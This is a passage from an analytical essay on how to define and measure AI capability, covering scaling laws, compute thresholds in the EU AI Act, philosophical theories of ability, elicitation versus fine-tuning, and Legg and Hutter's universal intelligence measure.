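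This explains some of the jumps but probably not all. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six such tasks was already improving in small models whose scores were stuck near chance. They also pointed out that jumps occur in classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. Like accuracy, both began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain point. The survey adds that Schaeffer and colleagues' test for a jump is too strict, because it would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models as a jump.

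Under the resource definition, the scoring rule is part of the task. An accountant who needs the whole sum to be right has an all-or-nothing task, so for her the abrupt gain is real. Partial-credit scores are still useful because they can show a series of models approaching the pass mark before any of them reaches it.

Scale often fails to predict the score on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed only noise or no trend. Details of the set-up could also change the result. Scores on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another that gave the models fewer answer choices.

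Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute C, without first predicting loss, using the formula −ln Q = A/C^α with separate constants for each test. Their 130 training runs included models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted scores on twelve popular tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across the tests, and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school maths problems.

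The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. Their method can therefore track an ability once it has begun to appear, but it cannot predict when that will happen. A curve that fits existing scores well can also fail when extended much further. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a curve based on loss closely fitted the scores on one test over the first 80,000 steps of training, but missed the score at 1.4 million steps by about nine percentage points. A measure designed for that task missed by 0.3 points.

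Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast a combined score of 0.3837 for a model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.3865. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others. This complicates the resource definition, because its X is a single task.

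In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 7,000 finished models from 2022 to 2026 and, for each of six tests, fitted a boundary that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83% for following instructions and 54% for the hardest problems in a set of competition maths. They then checked whether boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones with similar amounts of compute. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In maths, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, so the compute needed for a given score was falling.

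### What the three quantities leave out

D counts tokens regardless of their content. A trillion tokens of football results add as much to D as a trillion tokens of mathematical proofs, although only the proofs are much help with proving theorems. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking this, since models trained with the same compute on different data can perform differently on a task. The link between loss and capability also depends on the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that the link holds across changes in size and architecture as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A requirement D(X) therefore needs to specify which data as well as how much.

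Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations over time, and any figure for C(X) needs a date. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard collection of photographs halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Hardware also became cheaper, and the cost of training such a classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For recent AI systems, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a central rate of 0.92 log points a year, which means that the compute needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5-fold each year. The range is 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which compounds to between 3.5-fold and more than 400-fold over three years.

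The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Zhang and colleagues found that this later training matters more for some tasks than for others. Models that had only been pretrained came close to the best fully trained models on tests of knowledge, but were far behind on maths and on following instructions.

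In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. GPT-5 was still better at maths and programming. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by putting extra compute into the later stages of training a smaller model than by scaling up pretraining again. OpenAI had not published the figures, but if the estimate is right, ranking the two models by total training compute puts them in the wrong order for maths and programming.

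Inference compute can make up for some training. Krajewski and colleagues let models make up to k attempts at each programming problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The solution rate rose predictably with k, and it rose faster for models with more training compute. Repeated attempts are of little use without some way to recognise a correct one, such as a program that runs the code. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out intermediate steps, which also uses more inference compute, helped with maths problems only when the models had been trained with at least about 10²³ operations.

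Tools change the requirement more drastically. The ten-digit sums that took so much training in the first section are trivial for any model that can operate a calculator. Access to a searchable collection of text has a similar effect. Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as multiplying the data a model effectively sees, by a factor of about ten in one system. It seems more natural to put the calculator in X than to count it as part of the system S and add its circuits to P, because adding with a calculator is a different task from adding without one.

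### Efficiency and capability

Compute can be traded for many other things, but Tadepalli still divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of useful output they produce per unit of inference compute on the tasks they can do. Tadepalli separates the two because treating a system's overall power as a single quantity would imply that enough copies of a weak model add up to a strong one. By the same reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli rejects that conclusion.

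The paper uses this distinction to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In its model, doing more of one task does not make up for doing too little of another. Under the paper's central estimate of how far tasks can replace one another, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise research output to at most about six times what the humans would produce alone, even with unlimited efficiency. If it can do three-quarters of the tasks, the limit is about 35 times. Capability without efficiency is also not enough, because the AI then has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

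Acceleration requires capability and efficiency each to more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error. In 49% of simulated cases, both values were above 1, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it had the lower value in 80% of cases.

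Tadepalli counts improvements in quality as gains in efficiency. If a model starts to write better code for the same compute, most people would say that it has become more capable, and earlier work that Tadepalli cites classifies such gains that way. Tadepalli instead assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so doing a task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli acknowledges rejecting this assumption for research as a whole, but finds it easier to accept for a single task.

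Whether Tadepalli's classification is acceptable depends on how finely one divides the tasks. For filling in routine forms, a system that does the work twice as well may be worth about as much as one that does it at half the cost. For proving a theorem, a hundred nearly correct proofs are worth less than one correct proof. Under the resource definition, writing code with at most one bug per hundred lines and writing code with at most one bug per thousand lines are different tasks. A model that progresses from the first to the second has gained a capability. If it later does the second with less compute, it has become more efficient. The classification works when users care about the total amount of adequate work, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a system can reach a standard no system has reached before.

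### A resource definition in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications counted above. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold.

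As a resource definition, this keeps C, drops flexibility and data, and replaces X with a comparison with the best existing models. Unlike the definition, however, it does not make the resource condition an "if and only if" test. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its parameters, data, test results and number of users. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

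Much of the evidence above counts against compute as a proxy. If compute requirements fall 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 6 × 10²³ in three years, which is roughly the compute used to train Chinchilla and far below the threshold. Better data, better tools and more inference compute can also make a model more capable without increasing its training compute.

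It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. It should rise as the leading developers use more compute if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the first aim, but a model is no less dangerous once a better one appears.

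The best argument for using compute is that a developer has to plan and pay for it, so both the developer and a regulator can know the figure before the model exists, whereas test results come only afterwards. Pilz and colleagues add that more efficient algorithms let small developers catch up with what the leaders could do before, but also let the leaders do more with their larger budgets. Dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in the models of the largest spenders, and overseeing those companies addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". This justifies using compute to decide which models to examine first, but not treating a model below the threshold as harmless. The Commission's power to designate such models suggests that the Act's drafters recognised this.

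## Having a capability: trying, reliability and circumstances

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but examiners still have to find out what each model can do. A list of its successes and failures is not enough. A pianist who has not played all day can still play, and a child who hits the bullseye once may have been lucky. Philosophers have long studied the difference between doing something and being able to do it, mostly in people, but some of their work also applies to language models.

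### Succeeding if you try

On the conditional analysis, a popular account that goes back to David Hume in 1748, **S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried.** This gives the right answer for the pianist. It also explains why the fact that soycarts's mathematicians don't conserve the environment is little evidence that they can't, since they may never have tried. The resource definition does not mention trying.

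The analysis fails for people who cannot try. Suppose Ana is so afraid of spiders that she can't bring herself to try to pick one up. If she did try, she would succeed, because her hands work normally. The conditional is therefore true even though Ana can't pick up a spider.

In other cases, an agent can do something but would fail if it tried. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) gives the example of David, who can breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would think about his breathing and breathe abnormally. In another example, Susie steps into a lift in which someone has crossed the wires for the second and third floors. She can get to the second floor, but if she tries to, she will press "2" and arrive at the third.

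Some philosophers treat abilities as dispositions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dispositions are properties like fragility, the disposition to break when struck. An ability would then be a disposition to succeed when trying. But this definition still mentions trying, and *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that it has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

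Mandelkern and co-authors proposed a more promising repair in 2017, which lets the agent try something other than X. S can do X if some action is practically available to S and S would do X if S tried that action. David, for example, can play the piano for five minutes, and he will breathe normally while he does. Susie can try to go to the third floor. Ana has no such action, provided she is also unable to try anything else that would end with a spider in her hand.

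On this theory, ability depends heavily on which actions count as available. Suppose exactly one of ten buttons turns on an autopilot, and Jim doesn't know which. If his options are to press a button or not, the chance that he can turn on the autopilot is 10%. If his options are the ten separate buttons, he certainly can, because one of them works. Mandelkern accepts both readings but admits that the theory also allows readings that nobody seems to have in mind. For example, if the options are pairs of buttons, the chance is 50%, because one pair contains the right button and Jim would have to guess between the two. He suggests that people describe options either as coarsely or as finely as possible. This fits the examples, but he concedes that it is vague.

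### Lucky successes

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 that success doesn't prove ability. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and was right half the time. He concluded that he couldn't spell it even when he spelt it correctly. Many philosophers agree that an ability requires control over the outcome, and "Agentive Modals", a 2017 paper Mandelkern co-wrote, describes statements of ability as a kind of hypothetical guarantee.

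Mandelkern now uses judgments of probability to argue that ability does not require control. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw a dart at 3 pm. We would naturally put the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye at 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we already know that she has no control over where the dart lands.

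To address the possibility that people who answer 0.1% are estimating the chance that she *will* hit the bullseye, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit it falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she *can* stays at 0.1%, which is the chance of success given that she tries. In all his main examples, the chance that someone can do X is at least as high as the chance that she tries and succeeds. This follows from probability theory if trying and succeeding entails being able.

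The argument rests on Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, but it is a good reply to Kenny. On this argument, announcing that Susie can hit the bullseye would be wrong because the claim is very probably false. She may still be able to hit it on the one throw in a thousand that goes in.

However, the argument covers only specific abilities, which are abilities to do something at a particular time and place. A general ability is an ability to do that kind of thing across occasions. Susie may have been able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm without being generally able to hit bullseyes, and a champion who is drunk at 3 pm has the general ability but not the specific one. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that a single success does not prove a general ability. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write safe code usually means the general ability, so luck remains a problem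 for them. (A general ability is still an ability to do one kind of thing, and is not the same as being good at many tasks.)

### Which facts to hold fixed

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, holds that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. For example, an ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system are unsuitable. Lewis's are suitable, so he can speak Finnish relative to those facts. He can't if we also count the fact that he has never learnt the language, as we would when choosing an interpreter.

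Under the resource definition, Lewis has the flexibility and compute for Finnish but lacks the data. Whether he is sufficiently capable depends on whether the speaker holds his data fixed. Similarly, the answer for the small network depended on whether we used the trained-system reading or the recipe reading.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that compatibility is too weak, at least if it means logical compatibility. Speaking Finnish without having learnt it involves no contradiction, so on Lewis's theory an untaught person can speak it even relative to his lack of lessons. Adding the laws of physics to the fixed facts would not help much, since they don't stop him from producing the right sounds by accident. Mandelkern's probabilities show the same weakness. Susie's hitting the bullseye is almost certainly compatible with her strength and position,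 but the chance that she can hit it is only 0.1%. Ability therefore requires more than compatibility with the relevant facts, although Lewis was right that "can" is relative to them.

Researchers can measure how much a model's score depends on the conditions they hold fixed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text, and defines three probabilities of success for each task. *Natural capability* is the probability when the model gets no help with the task's prerequisites, *intrinsic capability* when researchers supply the correct prerequisites, and *resilience capability* when they supply false ones. Suppose a model asked to read a clock in a photograph succeeds 40% of the time by itself but 95% of the time when told where the hands point. The model can tell the time given a correct description of the hands, but it is weak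 at seeing where they point.

### A conditional analysis for language models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. They count only a language model's core function as the model. This function takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the procedure for choosing a token from the scores, the prompt, and any filter that blocks some outputs.

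Testing an ability also requires queries and a success condition. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success is the output 57. Harding and Sharadin point out three ways in which success on such tests can differ from ability:

- A model may succeed by chance. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a real model could give, but it can do almost nothing.
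- A model may fail only because of the conditions. Different prompts can make the same model do much better or worse, just as bad lighting can make an expert misjudge a vase.
- A model may succeed by doing something else. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer 57 is correct but is no evidence of addition.

The language model BERT, for example, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the sentences shared many words. It did worse on sentences that researchers had written to make those shortcuts fail.

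Harding and Sharadin define capability as follows. A model can do X if there are background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably across queries: *if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X*. The "best explained" clause takes the place of trying. It doesn't require the model to have intentions, and they use "try" only as a convenient label for it.

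They suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do X. Its output should change when the tester changes something relevant to X and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding should change its answer when the sum becomes 24 + 34, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 still answers 57 when the sum becomes 24 + 34, so it is not trying to add.

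The evaluator then runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, throws away the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums, changes the subject on 400 of them, and gets 570 of the other 600 right. Its raw score is 57%, but it succeeds on 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin would be wary of drawing conclusions if only a handful of attempts had remained.

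The behavioural test can be too generous, though. Suppose another model attempts all 1,000 sums and gets 600 right, but its wrong answers to the other 400 change each time someone rewords the question. Those 400 outputs fail the test, so the evaluator discards them and finds a success rate of 100%, even though the simplest description of this model is that it often adds badly. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and mention others that look at the computation inside the model. Evaluators who rely on behaviour alone should at least publish how many outputs they discarded, and why.

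Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for "reliably", because it depends on the ability. For example, a model that produces hate speech in even one set of circumstances may be a concern. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test cases, and treats a single failure as an observation that might come from ambiguous wording or a misread answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to stay significantly above a baseline and to be robust to small changes in the wording of questions and prompts.

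A model that never tries raises the same problem as Ana. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model try less often and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it does try. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, we would probably say that it had lost the ability, but the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They reply that they could adopt the fix from 2017 and require that an action be practically available to the model. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce some text that counts as doing it. Under this requirement, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability, and a model doesn't count as able to answer any question just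 because some string of words is the answer.

The distinction between general and specific ability applies to filters too. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to produce harmful output, but the model and filter together can't produce any. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions lacks the general ability to answer such questions, but it may have the specific ability in a workplace where nobody asks anything else.

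### Comparing models under their best conditions

Harding and Sharadin argue that giving two models the same prompt can be as unfair as testing two people in lighting that suits only one of them. They recommend finding the conditions under which each model does best. Suppose model A scores 70% without worked examples and 72% with a few, while model B scores 60% and 80%. On their account B is more capable, even though A scores higher without examples. The explanation clause rules out cheating, such as putting the answer in the prompt, because repeating the answer is not an attempt at the task.

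This is the right way to compare what models can do, but "best conditions" really means the best that anyone has found, so a developer who tries 1,000 prompts has an advantage over one who tries ten. Also, if B reaches 80% only by writing out ten times as many steps, it needs more inference compute, which counts separately under the resource definition. A fair comparison should therefore fix the compute per question and the effort put into finding prompts, or at least report both.

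### Three technical definitions

OpenAI's researchers needed a definition of capability for a different purpose when they introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they wanted to show that a model can produce worse work than it is capable of. They gave two sufficient conditions for being capable of X:

- Someone can get the model to do X by prompting, by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than it saw in pretraining, or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities and adds no new ones.
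- The model is capable of another task Y, and we know that it needs to do X in order to do Y.

The researchers placed three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when the earlier solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy examples, since it did better after correct ones.

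The condition about Y is hard to apply without looking inside the model. For example, a model can work out whether 4,817 + 2,966 is odd or even from the last digits, without adding the numbers. Even if a model does compute X on the way to Y, it may be unable to output X when asked.

A second definition treats capability as matching a function. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) writes it as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f behaves approximately like the target function g on every input in the domain A. For example, g might be addition and A the whole numbers below a million. Naming the domain matters because models fail on inputs where people would not. GPT-4 counted less accurately when the right answer was a number rare in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. The definition also requires an argument that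 the match extends to untested inputs, which learning theory can sometimes provide. The paper also considers looking for capabilities in the circuits inside a network. On this view, a model could be capable of addition even if the relevant circuit is rarely active.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a third definition, based on probability, in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They call a problem feasible for a model if each attempt succeeds with probability at least δ = 1/K, where K is the number of attempts the user can allow. With K = 8, δ is 0.125. They put a problem in the "null set" if the probability is below about 0.023, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after 128 attempts without success. They call problems between these two thresholds transitional.

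A system at the feasibility threshold gives one correct answer in eight attempts on average, but its chance of getting at least one right in eight attempts is only 1 − 0.875⁸, or about 66%. Unlike the other two definitions, though, this one states how inference compute affects capability.

Wang and colleagues use it to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new capabilities or only brings out old ones. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, which is well inside the null set. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem becomes 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and the problem is feasible. The researchers trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success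 on the longer problems correlated with the product of the probabilities of getting each step right, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

They conclude that training creates new capabilities. But by their own definition, a user who could make about 412 attempts would have found the five-step problem feasible before the training, because 412 × 0.0024 is about 1. Other researchers have found that such training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts, and they take this as evidence that training only brings out capabilities the model already has. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how many attempts to allow (K).

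### When does elicitation become teaching?

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can already do. Suppose a model fails at a task with every prompt anyone has tried, but succeeds after fine-tuning on 50 examples. Could the original model do the task?

| Definition | Verdict on the original model | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex conditions | Capable | Whether the 50 examples brought X out or added it |
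| Matching a function | Not capable | Which inputs and prompts are in the domain |
| Success probability | Not capable if each attempt succeeds less than 12.5% of the time | The number of attempts |

*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. By that standard X is absent, but it would have been latent if the same 50 examples had worked in the prompt. It seems odd that the answer should depend on whether the examples are used for training or put in the prompt.

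The Codex conditions wrongly compare n with the amount of pretraining data. At 20 tokens per entry, the earlier list of 10,000 random telephone numbers comes to 200,000 tokens, a seven-millionth of the data used to train Chinchilla. Fine-tuning on the list would count as "much smaller", but if the numbers were not in the pretraining data, the original model could not have learned any of them. Even one example can teach a model something new if it contains a number that was not in the pretraining data. Conversely, it might take 1,000 examples to stop a model from refusing medical questions, but they teach it no medicine if none of them contains medical information.

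The boundary depends on how much of X the examples supply, so no single value of n marks it. If fine-tuning on 50 of the telephone numbers led a model to recite the other 9,950, the model must have stored those already, because nobody can work out one random number from another. Addition is harder to judge, since the sums share a rule that a good learner might pick up from a few examples.

One could then compare n with n₀, the number of examples that an otherwise similar model would need if its pretraining data contained nothing about X. If n is 50 and n₀ is 100,000, pretraining supplied most of the capability and fine-tuning mainly elicited it. If the two are about equal, as they would be for unseen telephone numbers, fine-tuning taught the capability. The comparison model should still know the language of the questions, or n₀ will mostly measure how many examples the model needs to learn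 to read. Training such a model is expensive, and removing every trace of X from the data may be impossible, so n₀ will usually be an estimate.

This makes the difference between elicitation and teaching a matter of degree, as Harding and Sharadin also hold. They treat the fine-tuned model as a new model and see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and further training. If the model needs very little fine-tuning to do the task, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the compute that fine-tuning needs.

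A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about its capabilities than a success, because a better prompt might have worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that prompting and fine-tuning can reveal a capability but can't rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

The resource definition's data term doesn't fit this case well. Fifty examples of 200 tokens each would increase Chinchilla's training data by one part in 140 million. If training on them takes a model from failing at X to succeeding, we would now judge it capable, though the total D has hardly changed. Either the original model already had enough data and lacked only elicitation, or the examples were worth far more per token than the rest, and D doesn't show which.

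A better formulation would state openly how much further data is allowed: *S is sufficiently capable of X given at most n further examples*. The circumstances of the task then determine n. A member of the public who uses a chatbot through a website can add only what fits in the prompt, while someone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune on as many examples as they can collect and afford to process. The same model may therefore be capable of X for the second person but not for the first.

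### Does a ball prefer to roll downhill?

All these definitions assume that what a system can do is separate from what it is trying to do. But a ball on a hill is capable of rolling downhill, and we could also describe it, under gravity, as "preferring" to do so. It is then unclear how the preference differs from the capability.

One answer is that only people have preferences here. *Capabilities* (2024) argues that a disposition becomes a capability when people have an interest in using it. A screwdriver's disposition to open paint cans is a capability if people want to open cans with it. On this view, the ball's disposition to roll is a capability in a child's marble run but not on an empty hillside. Mandelkern similarly says that if there is a 70% chance that a lift will carry three thousand pounds when someone loads it, there is a 70% chance that it can. The person loading the lift does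 the trying. Likewise, "the ball can roll to the bottom" would mean that it will if you let go.

This explains how people talk about balls and lifts, but it doesn't help with systems that pursue goals without anyone loading them. For those, one can ask whether someone could change what the system aims at without changing what it can achieve. Many chess programs search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search finds moves that lose. This reverses the program's aim but leaves its ability to look ahead unchanged. The ball has no separate part that sets its aim. To make it go elsewhere, someone has to reshape the ball or the hill, which changes both where it can go and where it "prefers" to go, because for the ball these are the same property.

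Language models are more like the chess program, at least in part. Suppose a user asks a model to answer 100 true-or-false questions incorrectly, and it gets all 100 wrong. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the model must still have been able to identify the correct answers, which it avoided because of the instruction.

Refusals make it harder to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or isn't trying. A model that refuses to answer chemistry questions may know the answers or may know no chemistry at all, and its refusals look the same in both cases. Fine-tuning it on examples that contain no chemistry could stop the refusals without teaching it the answers. If the model then answers correctly, it already knew the chemistry. If it answers wrongly, it probably didn't, although a better prompt might still bring out the right answers.

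## Capability for one task and general capability

A model that can answer chemistry questions may still be unable to read a clock in a photograph. The definitions in the last section apply to one task at a time, but people also call one system more capable than another without naming a task, as if capability were a single quantity.

Task-relative capability is a relation between a system, a success condition and the circumstances in which the system has to meet it. An overall level of capability would be a property of the system alone, like its weight. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because computers play much better. Task-relative capability leaves nothing to dispute here, because beating almost any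 human and beating the best programs are two tasks with different success conditions, and Carlsen can do the first but not the second. Capability for a task also depends on circumstances. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a language model is helpless on an unpowered server in the desert, and that almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea.

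### Objections to the relative notion

The relative notion may seem trivial, because every system is capable of something; even a stone can hold a door open. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a mathematical version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In their setting, a policy is a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. If one policy earns more than another in some environment, the two must at some point have acted differently after the same history. Leike and Hutter construct a second environment that replays this history, then gives the full reward forever to a policy that acts as the lower-earning one did, and nothing to any other. So whenever a policy earns more than one that always does nothing, there is another environment where it earns less.

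The proof makes "capable of something" an empty description, but "capable of X" is still informative because it can be false. A stone, for example, cannot filter the accountant's email. The objection applies only to people who call a system sufficiently capable without naming the task.

Someone can also define a task to fit the system. Suppose a spam filter catches 960 of 1,000 junk emails, and its seller then defines the task as catching those 960. The filter does this task perfectly, but the task includes no new emails, so the result doesn't help predict what the filter will do tomorrow. If the seller instead names a general class, such as junk that mentions a lottery, anyone can test the filter on new examples, and the accountant can see that this class is only part of what she wanted the filter to catch.

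One could also require tasks to have short descriptions. This would exclude many made-to-fit tasks, because a task that rewards exactly what a complicated policy does takes about as long to describe as the policy itself. It would not exclude all of them, since "do nothing" is a very short description and an idle system does it perfectly. A task is worth discussing because somebody wants it done. That is a fact about people, not about the system, so it has to be added to the relative notion of capability from outside.

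The third objection is that one performance can be described as many different tasks. A program that answers 57 to "23 + 34" has added two numbers, produced an odd number, and produced a multiple of 19. One success is evidence for all of these capabilities, and changing the sum, as in Harding and Sharadin's test, can distinguish between them. Similarly, one speech by Goodall can be a complete act of advocacy and a small part of securing rights.

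Sometimes two descriptions of a system's capability imply different results only in cases that nobody has tried. For example, a model that passed an exam may have learned the subject or may have only memorised the answers. Some claims about capability are therefore hard to verify, but that doesn't make them incoherent.

### Adding up performance over every environment

General capability is a summary of performance over many tasks. The most ambitious summary comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who start from the idea that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

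**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.**

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. The rewards also define the goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one.

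K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has about a million times the weight of one that takes 50.

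The weights in the sum must be unequal because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

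The weights explain why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Although Deep Blue is better at chess, Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations, and picks the best one 90% of the time.

K also depends on the reference machine, which determines the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a ten-bit difference in K can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

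Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. AIXI is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. Leike and Hutter take the first action AIXI would choose and imagine an environment where this action leads to no reward forever, while any other leads to full reward. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the others share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of the machine that sets the weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

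Leike and Hutter call the machines behind such results unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, so they rejected a common way of discounting future rewards because it left a free parameter. But the choice of machine is also a free parameter. Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they could only approximate the score, because K is not computable.

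### Two systems and three tasks

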